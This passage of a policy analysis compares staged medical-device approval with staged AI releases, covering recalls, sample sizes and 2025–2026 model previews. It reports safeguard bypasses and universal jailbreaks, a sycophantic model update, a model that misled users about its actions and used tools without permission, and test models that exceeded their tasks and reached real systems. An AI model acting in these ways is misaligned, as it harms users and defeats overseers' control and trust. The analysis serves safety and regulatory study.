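Premarket approval usually requires clinical studies, while 510(k) clearance often doesn't. Comparing their recall rates is an imperfect test of whether human studies prevent harm, because the results depend heavily on how researchers do the counting.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious category. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. But far more devices use the 510(k) route. In fiscal 2025, 510(k)s made up about 98% of the combined submissions for the two routes. If the mix was similar in the earlier period, 510(k) devices had fewer serious recalls than their numbers would predict.

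The analysis of 28,556 devices mentioned earlier, which did adjust for the number of devices, also found a lower recall rate for 510(k) devices. But those devices are less risky and companies study them less after sale, so the lower rate is not evidence against clinical testing.

Recall statistics also group together devices with very different testing histories. Sprint Fidelis counts as a device with premarket approval, although Medtronic had no clinical trial of the new design. It would be more useful to compare similar devices, such as defibrillator leads. Researchers could check whether the versions tested in patients failed less often than those that reached the market through a supplement without new patient data. They would also need to know how many people received each version and how long they had it.

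### Which failures larger stages would have fixed

| Device | Would a larger early study have helped? | What else was necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | Yes | A randomized control group |
| Essure | Only partly | Several more years of follow-up and a comparison group |
| Sprint Fidelis | Yes, but it would have had to be very large | A rule requiring human testing of the new design, and at least 30 months of follow-up |
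| Björk-Shiley valve | Probably not much, because a strut had already broken | Full disclosure and an independent investigation of the first fracture |
| Ancure | No | Direct reports from hospitals and protection for employees who spoke up |

The Wingspan stent is the best argument for larger stages. At the stroke rates SAMMPRIS later found, a randomized trial of about 360 patients would have had an 80% chance of detecting the harm, and most of the strokes would have occurred within a day of treatment. Enrollment might have taken a few years because the condition is uncommon, but the trial could have spared many later patients. Detecting the harm from the Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wire would have taken about 2,500 patients and at least 30 months, which is a lot to require for every redesigned wire.

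Studying more patients would have helped least where companies hid problems. In the Ancure case, the FDA needed accurate reports about the patients who already had the device.

AI developers can collect data much faster than device companies can, but a large number of tasks can lead them to overestimate how much they have learned. In the four-stage illustration, 200 users give the model 50,000 tasks, which is plenty to reveal a fault that occurs in 1 task in 1,000. But if the model seriously harms 1 person in 1,000, perhaps because of an uncommon health condition, there is only an 18% chance that the 200 users include such a person, no matter how many tasks they give the model.

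## What staged AI releases have caught and missed

AI developers have released some models in steps since 2019. No developer in the cases below publicly attributed a halt to a report from a small first group of users. The problems that changed a release were found in laboratory tests, in attacks on the model by outside researchers, or after the model was available to everyone. Developers may have quietly fixed smaller problems that early users reported.

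### GPT-2

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how well people and software could recognize the model's writing. They found no strong evidence of misuse, and OpenAI went ahead with each step.

That result was hard to interpret because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies. The delay gave researchers several months to work on detection. But if they had found serious misuse, OpenAI could only have withheld the next version.

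### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

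The update combined several training changes, including one that rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Device makers can have the same problem when many modest changes add up.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release:

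- Automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
- Expert testers talked with the model at length. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.
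- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and usage with those for the old one. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between favorable numbers and the unease of a few experts. It launched because users had responded positively, and later said this was "the wrong call."

The A/B test had a comparison group, which many device studies lack, but it failed because it measured the wrong outcome. A sycophantic model is good at winning approval, so it will tend to do well in a test that counts approval. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. Testing ten times as many users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

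OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the launch, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which is very fast by the standards of device law. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update had gone from a small test to general use in about a day.

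If OpenAI had given the update to only 1% of its users for those two days, or about 5 million people a week, the same complaints would probably have appeared, and most users would never have received the faulty version. Such an intermediate step has few drawbacks when a fault is common and appears quickly.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but they will probably include few of the people who rely on ChatGPT for emotional support.

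### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to it.

Tests had already shown what the model could do. By the time the partners got access, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

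The partners then tried it on their own code. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its team judged the false alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Anthropic model.

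Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. According to its figures, few of the flaws it found had been repaired by late May.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
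| Reported to the software's maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the reported flaws went to maintainers unchecked, because those maintainers had asked for them directly. Only about one in seven reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gives some innocent explanations, including that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also says maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

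The limited release of Mythos Preview is the best example so far of an AI release revealing something that tests of the model could not. Laboratory tests could show that the model found flaws quickly, but not how long a volunteer would take to confirm a flaw, write a patch and persuade users to install it.

The finding had less influence on the next step. On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It would release such models to the public only with stronger safeguards against misuse. In the May 22 update, it said no company had strong enough safeguards, and 18 days after that update it released a public model with new ones.

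If a stage is meant to give defenders time, the share of serious flaws they have repaired is an obvious measure of when to end it. Anthropic did not announce a target for repairs. The May update also gives no figures for misuse by partners or for cases where the model exceeded its permissions, so it measures the benefits of limited access much better than the risks.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

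Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a small number of Glasswing partners exclusive access to Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
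| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls on Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 7 | OpenAI begins to expand the GPT-5.6 preview globally |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, it applied export controls that took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

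Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but it was right to examine how much Fable 5 added to the tools already available.

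The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses, to block the Amazon technique. It does so in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic said the government had allowed it for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). That order makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who could use each model. But they published no measurable standard for Fable 5's return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

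The partners could not have found this bypass while using Mythos Preview, a different model without Fable 5's new safeguards. Anthropic considered a public release acceptable because of those safeguards, but they were first widely used at that release. A short preview of Fable 5 itself, with outside researchers paid to attack it, might have caught the problem before millions of people could use the model.

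Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The proposed scale considers four things:

1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it makes possible
3. how much effort an attacker needs to use it
4. how easily other people could find it.

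Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act on a jailbreak, and it later published a draft scale and asked for criticism. If such a scale had been in place before June 9, the company and the government could have agreed on which findings would justify a shutdown.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI's next release was more restricted from the start. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to start with a few government-approved partners, the first such request before an American model's launch. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer."

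OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) comes closer than any other announcement here to stating a research question. The company wanted to know whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work reliably and efficiently. But it did not say what rate of wrongly blocked requests would be too high, or what result would extend the preview. It expected a general release within weeks, and the preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI also opposed making government-controlled access the long-term default, arguing that this would keep useful tools from people who needed them.

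According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said on the evening of July 7, two days before general release, that it was expanding the preview globally. That left little time to learn from the larger group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which came out with the public release, has no section on what the preview partners found. It describes three other sources of evidence about jailbreaks in much more detail.

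Four private testing companies had been attacking the system since June 3, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before the public launch. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks. The best of these attacks initially succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking test, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

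The UK's AISI had the most worrying results. In every round of testing, often within hours, its researchers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as developing attack code. But the testers had advantages over real attackers, including access to the exact policy wording and to the reasoning of the system that checked the model's answers. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak and released the model, although AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

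OpenAI also tried to predict how GPT-5.6 would behave in ordinary conversations without exposing anyone to it. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, had GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 each rewrite the final reply, and compared the results. The overall rate of prohibited content was about the same, but prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6.

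This resembles the shadow deployments that the FDA has discussed for medical AI, though it uses old conversations instead of live ones. It has a comparison group and a clear outcome, but it covers only a single reply, so it cannot show how a person would react or how a long conversation would develop. OpenAI also could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its method too much. Testing such forecasts would be a good use of a preview. The developer could publish a predicted rate for each problem and then count how often it occurred among the first users.

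### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised the safety concerns during internal testing.

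In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain also said that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release.

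This is the clearest case in which evidence of a safety problem changed a release. The evidence came from a test rather than a release stage, so the case supports testing but does not show that a small public release would have caught the problem. The two faults would also make a limited release harder to monitor, because early users may not know there is anything to report if a model hides what it has done.

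OpenAI's standard is unclear from the outside because the company has not published a threshold. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, that model was also more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users wanted. OpenAI released it in July because the absolute rates were low. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or the company may have become stricter after a summer of reports about AI agents misbehaving.

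Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The case supports both sides of the dispute over permission. OpenAI held back a valuable product without being legally required to, which supporters of voluntary staging say developers can do. But the public learned of the decision from a newspaper report and OpenAI's response to it, and another developer with similar results might have chosen differently.

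The decision did not delay OpenAI for very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, seven weeks later.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. To improve security and alignment, it had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In his view, AI is at such a dangerous point that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely." He had already called for a slowdown in September, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

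The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could presumably still give a new model to selected partners. Its condition for ending the pause is similar to the one it set for Mythos-class models in May. That earlier condition did not prevent the Fable 5 episode, because Anthropic judged its own safeguards strong enough and outside researchers soon found a way around them. An independent check before the pause ends would be more reassuring. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with, outsiders with access similar to employees', could do it.

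As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The wait adds a small stage to the model's internal use, which a rule about public release would not cover. Two weeks could be enough to notice frequent failures in ordinary work. The wait would be more useful if the company said in advance what it would look for and what would make it wait longer.

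### How the releases compare with a device study

Many early device studies have no comparison group, so it would be unfair to expect one from every AI preview. But even a study of ten patients needs a written plan. The table compares the four releases and the GPT-4o user test against five features of a good study. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no outside users, and Anthropic's current pause.

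| Release | Written question | Comparison group | Outcome fixed in advance | Stopping rule | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Broad: do people misuse the model? | No | None published | None published | Yes |
| GPT-4o user test | Do users prefer the new version? | Yes, users of the old version | Ratings, preferences and usage, but no published threshold | None published | A summary, after the withdrawal |
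| Mythos Preview | Broad: can it help defenders? | No, though Mozilla compared it with an older model | None published | None published | Yes, mostly counts of flaws |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None published | No | None published | None published | Anthropic's account of the bypass |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Yes: do safeguards limit misuse without blocking normal work? | No | None published | None published | Detailed test results, but no section on partners' findings |

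Without stopping rules, the more limited of two findings led to a much stronger response. In June the government's action took Fable 5 offline over a narrow bypass that, according to Anthropic, exposed none of the model's unusual abilities. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. The cases differ, since OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch and the two models may not be equally dangerous. Still, a rule agreed in advance would have made at least one of these decisions easier to defend.

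AI developers are more open than device companies. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure four days after it began the withdrawal, whereas the FDA generally won't disclose that an early device study exists. But AI developers choose what to publish. A company can describe its successful partners in detail and omit an incident at another, and no public registry shows what the company originally planned to measure.

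OpenAI could have turned the GPT-5.6 preview into a reasonable study without much extra work. For example, it could have randomly divided the partners' working days between the new safeguards and the lighter ones from GPT-5.5, then had reviewers examine 1,000 legitimate requests from each group. If the new safeguards had blocked 40 and the old ones 10, the increase would have been 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence range of about 1.6 to 4.4. The true uncertainty would have been somewhat greater because requests from the same partner tend to be alike. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to accept an increase of no more than 1 point, it would have adjusted the safeguards before expanding access.

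To measure misuse, which that study would not do, OpenAI could require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak within a fixed time, say 100 hours. This would be more practical than allowing no universal jailbreaks at all, which might block every model, because OpenAI expects some to exist for any system and Anthropic doubts that a model can be fully resistant. GPT-5.6 would probably have failed the 100-hour test, since AISI often needed only a few hours to find one.

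## Whether exposure to a general-purpose model can be limited and measured

Staging suits medical devices partly because the FDA can say what a device such as a hip implant is and roughly what can go wrong with it, and because the harm stays mostly with the patient. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make FDA-style approval workable, and frontier models meet several of them poorly. An AI model can change from week to week, fail in ways nobody has identified, and hurt people who have never heard of it.

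### What counts as the product

Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of hip implant patients because all of them received nearly the same implant. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies can change an AI model's risks after its release by training it further or by building it into software that gives it new tools. Suppose one company uses a model to summarize letters, while another lets it order goods from suppliers. A regulator could monitor the summaries for a year, find no harm, and still learn almost nothing about the risks of letting the model place orders.

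The lack of a single intended use also makes evidence look stronger than it is. In the four-stage illustration, the first 200 users give the model 50,000 tasks. If a certain failure never occurred, the rule of three would put its true rate below about 0.006%. But if those tasks were divided equally among 500 kinds of work, each kind would have had only 100 tasks, and the model could still fail in 3% of the tasks of any one kind.

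A regulator could fix much of this by defining the product as a configuration of exact weights, standing instructions, safeguards and tools. The developer would report results separately for each configuration and type of work, and combine them only if tests showed similar behavior. The regulator could also limit the first stage to ten kinds of work. With 5,000 tasks for each, the 3% would fall to 0.06%, but the stage would produce no evidence about the other 490 kinds.

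### Updates during a stage

Device companies need new approval for significant changes during a study, but AI developers often change a model while people are using it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company estimated that the updated model's responses in difficult mental health conversations fell short of its standards 65% less often than the August version's.

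That was a large improvement, but a regulator that had measured the rate of bad responses in September would have had a figure nearly three times too high for the product people were using by late October. An update can also make a model worse, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The developer could keep the study group on one version while other users move to the next. Comparing the two groups would show what the update changed. Urgent fixes would have to be an exception, since no developer should leave people on a version that it knows responds badly to suicidal users. After such a fix, researchers would need to treat the data from before and after it as evidence about two different products.

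Measurement methods also change. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with its past ones. With users' permission, a developer could keep a sample of old conversations and rescore it whenever its method changed.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Drug regulators know to check the liver, because many drugs strain it and doctors have studied the damage for decades. They can estimate how often a new drug will cause such damage. Carpenter and Ezell describe AI regulators as worse off in two ways. Sometimes regulators can name a possible harm but have no sound basis for giving it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. At other times nobody has thought of the harm at all. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

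*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the same work, suggests a "speculative pathology" in which imagining possible failures is at least as important as assigning probabilities to them. Before each stage, a regulator could ask outside experts to write down how the release might go wrong and what the first signs would be. Monitors would then look for those signs. But Carpenter and Ezell caution that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, because regulators also have to consider how people would react to the danger.

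Experts will still miss things, but people monitoring a small stage can notice failures they were not looking for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access, then restored it after improving its safeguards. This is better evidence for small first stages than any of the outside previews provide, though the users were the developer's own staff.

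To make such discoveries more likely, a regulator could require staff to read a random sample of sessions without a checklist. It could also ask early users what surprised them. The testers who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off would then have had a formal way to delay the launch.

### Why 200 users can harm millions

If a company implants a heart-valve clip in ten patients, a defect in the clip can injure at most ten people. Limiting the number of people who use an AI model doesn't cap the harm in this way, because one user can harm many people who never use it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 vetted users would use a model to successfully attack a computer system that a million people depend on. With 200 users, the chance of an attack is about 2%, and the expected number of people harmed is 20,000, or 100 per user.

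Such a stage would still end without an attack 98% of the time, and the developer could then truthfully report that nobody had been hurt. Keeping the group small reduces the chance of a disaster but not its size.

Limiting what the model can reach would reduce harm from accidents more than limiting the number of users. A regulator might let first-stage users connect the model only to systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people each, and require a person to approve any action outside those systems. That would cap the damage from an ordinary mistake, but it would not stop a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password from taking the model's advice and carrying out an attack by other means. The strict test before the first stage should cover that danger.

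### People who never agreed to take part

Users can give informed consent, at least in a small stage, but it is harder to get consent from the other people the model affects. For example, a property company in the first stage might sign a consent form and then use the model to rank tenants' repair requests. A tenant whose broken heating is ranked last would be affected without having consented.

In this case the company could tell tenants about the model, let them ask for a person to rank their requests, and correct mistakes before anyone spends a week in the cold. The European rules on real-world testing rely on the same idea.

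Notice is much less useful when the model helps to run something that everyone shares, such as a regional power network, because residents cannot opt out of the network for 30 days. American device rules allow some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but those patients may benefit from the treatment, while an outsider who loses power gets nothing from the study. An ethics panel could therefore exclude uses that might do irreversible harm to outsiders, and the developer could agree in advance to compensate anyone the model harms. Together, these measures would give outsiders some of the protection that consent gives patients, though neither amounts to consent.

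### Why vetted users are a poor guide to the public

Vetting customers makes an early stage safer, but its results less informative about a wider release. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of the public would try to use a new model for fraud, and vetting removes 95% of them. About one of 20,000 vetted customers would then be a fraudster. A developer who extrapolated from that figure would expect 100 fraudsters among 2 million ordinary users, but the actual number would be about 2,000.

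Vetting also excludes many vulnerable people. Unlike an engineer who uses a model at work among colleagues, a lonely person who talks to it at two in the morning may have nobody who would notice if something is wrong. Harms to such people could be common among the public and still be absent from a preview for companies.

One remedy is to run two small groups at the same time, giving vetted organizations the full model and a random sample of ordinary adults a version with its most dangerous capabilities blocked. The second group would give a much better estimate of everyday problems, although people who accept the invitation may still differ from those who decline. The developer could also pay skilled testers to try to misuse the model as criminals would, which can show whether an attack is possible but not how many people will attempt it.

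### Harms that need a crowd

Some harms appear only when many people use a model at once. If 200 job seekers each use a model to send 50 well-written applications, employers across the country receive 10,000 more applications and hardly notice. If 2 million people do the same, employers receive 100 million more. Although no single application does any harm, employers may respond by rejecting most applicants automatically, so that everyone works harder and good candidates do worse.

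The flood of useful flaw reports from Claude Mythos Preview overloaded volunteer maintainers in much the same way.

Interactions between AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, could grow faster than the number of users. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 agents and almost 200 million among 20,000, so 100 times as many agents make about 10,000 times as many pairs. Most pairs will never interact, so these counts are upper limits. But if agents bargain with each other or copy each other's mistakes, a regulator who expects 100 times as much harm at the next stage could be far too optimistic.

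Copies of a model also share faults, which violates the rule of three's assumption of independence. A developer's update can introduce the same fault into every copy on the same day.

A developer could look for crowd effects early by concentrating its users, for example by offering the model to most employers and job seekers in one town instead of scattering the same number of accounts across a country. If job seekers used the model to flood employers with applications, the problem would appear while the release was still small. Simulations with thousands of agents could also help, although they may not predict how people would respond. Neither method would be very reliable for a national financial market, which can't be reproduced in a single town.

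### Counting a rare harm

A developer has to watch many users to learn about an uncommon problem, as OpenAI's October 2025 figures show. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the first estimate alongside a figure of 800 million weekly users, and together they imply about 560,000 people a week.

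At a rate of 0.07%, a developer needs about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in a week (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9993, the formula behind the rule of three). With 200 users, the chance is 13%, and with 20,000 the developer should expect about 14 cases.

Those 14 cases would not show that the model had harmed anyone, because some users will be in crisis whatever the model does. OpenAI notes that mental illness and emotional distress exist in every society. To find out whether a new model makes such crises more common, researchers need to compare its users with a similar group. The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the conventional 5% significance level, assuming a rate of 0.07% in the comparison group.

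| Effect of the new model | Rate with the new model | People needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate | 0.14% | 34,000 | 67,000 |
| Raises it by half | 0.105% | 112,000 | 224,000 |
| Raises it by a tenth | 0.077% | 2.4 million | 4.7 million |

The second stage in the illustration, with 20,000 users, is too small for the developer to reliably detect even a doubling. The third stage has 2 million users. If the developer gave half of them the old model, it could detect a 50% increase but would probably miss a 10% increase. Among 800 million users, a 10% increase would mean another 56,000 people each week.

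The real study would be harder, because software has to find the cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real ones. Suppose 700 people in a million are in crisis, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people who are in crisis and about 1,000 who are not. Human reviewers could remove many of the errors, but when clinicians judged whether responses to sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

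People in a comparison group without a chatbot would leave no conversations to examine, so researchers would have to use surveys or medical records for both groups. Comparing an old model with a new one is easier, but it cannot show whether using either model is worse than using no chatbot.

For these reasons, a small stage should count the model's bad responses as well as emergencies. A developer can test for bad responses before release, without anyone having to be in crisis, by giving the model hundreds of difficult conversations. OpenAI reports that, as scored by automated graders, its updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27%. It is uncertain how much a better response helps the person who receives it.

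### A randomized trial of chatbot use

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have shown that a controlled study of ordinary chatbot use is practical. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial, approved by an ethics board, that followed 981 adults for four weeks. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

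The trial randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. A third used text, a third used a neutral voice and a third used a more emotionally expressive voice. Within each group, some people chose their own topics, some discussed a set personal topic each day and others a set impersonal one. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

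On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized a little less. Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their condition at the start. This is a useful warning, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose life was getting worse for another reason might have talked more. The comparison between text and voice is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to each at random. At a given amount of use, people with either voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people with text, though the difference was smaller among heavy users.

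A trial of this size is better suited to detecting common, gradual effects than rare ones. If each participant had a 0.07% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, there would be about an even chance of seeing no cases among 981 people that week. The participants were also fairly light users. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and more than 70% had never used a companion chatbot, the kind designed to act as a friend or partner.

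A developer could improve on this design during an ordinary preview. It could invite 2,000 people, giving half of them access immediately and the other half access four weeks later. The people waiting would provide the comparison that the MIT trial lacked.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer release that model in stages. A regulator could still learn about some harms from victims and the police, but it could not calculate the rate of harm without knowing how many people were using the model.

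The evidence from earlier stages may also stop applying when a model is released for download. Suppose 2 million people have used a hosted model safely because its filters blocked requests for attack code. Their use is evidence about the model and its filters together, but the download contains only the model.

Before publishing a model for download, the developer should have skilled testers remove its safeguards, retrain it for harmful tasks and measure what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on models that resist harmful retraining, but leave open whether it will succeed. If the model is too dangerous without its safeguards, a longer hosted stage will not make it suitable for download. If it is safe enough, the hosted stages can still reveal ordinary faults that the developer should fix before publication.

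### Use before the first outside user

An unreleased AI model may already be writing code for its developer, whereas a failed drug usually sits unused and is unlikely to hurt anyone. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can create unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model may do so because someone could steal it. Stages that begin with the first customer therefore start too late to cover these risks.

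In 2026, several models affected outsiders while developers or governments were still testing them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained access to real companies' systems after a configuration error connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed similar accidents about a week before Anthropic's first announcement.

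In a separate series of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

The testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models, so these results do not show how often customers would have the same problem. But the tests demonstrated that a model with no users can still expose outsiders to harm. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. A staged permission could go further by requiring that, before a dangerous test starts, an independent party check that it is isolated.

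Detection was also slow. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 records but missed the relevant set. A 24-hour reporting rule is of little use if nobody notices the incident for seven months.

*Beware delaying public deployment* opposes holding back a public release unless developers postpone development and internal use too.

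In November 2026, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a minimum testing period before internal use. It would work as follows:

1. The developer saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights.
2. For a fixed period, employees may use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90.
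3. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The hash would identify which product the developer had tested, because changing the weights produces a new hash. It could not show whether the change mattered, so the proposal covers a whole family of models once any version becomes substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

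Even ten days would be longer than some outside testers have had. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. But annawang acknowledges that short tests may miss problems involving long tasks, a model's memory or large groups of agents. These problems are the most likely to matter when a company uses thousands of agents for its own research.

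Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower, since it covers only research into more capable AI. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

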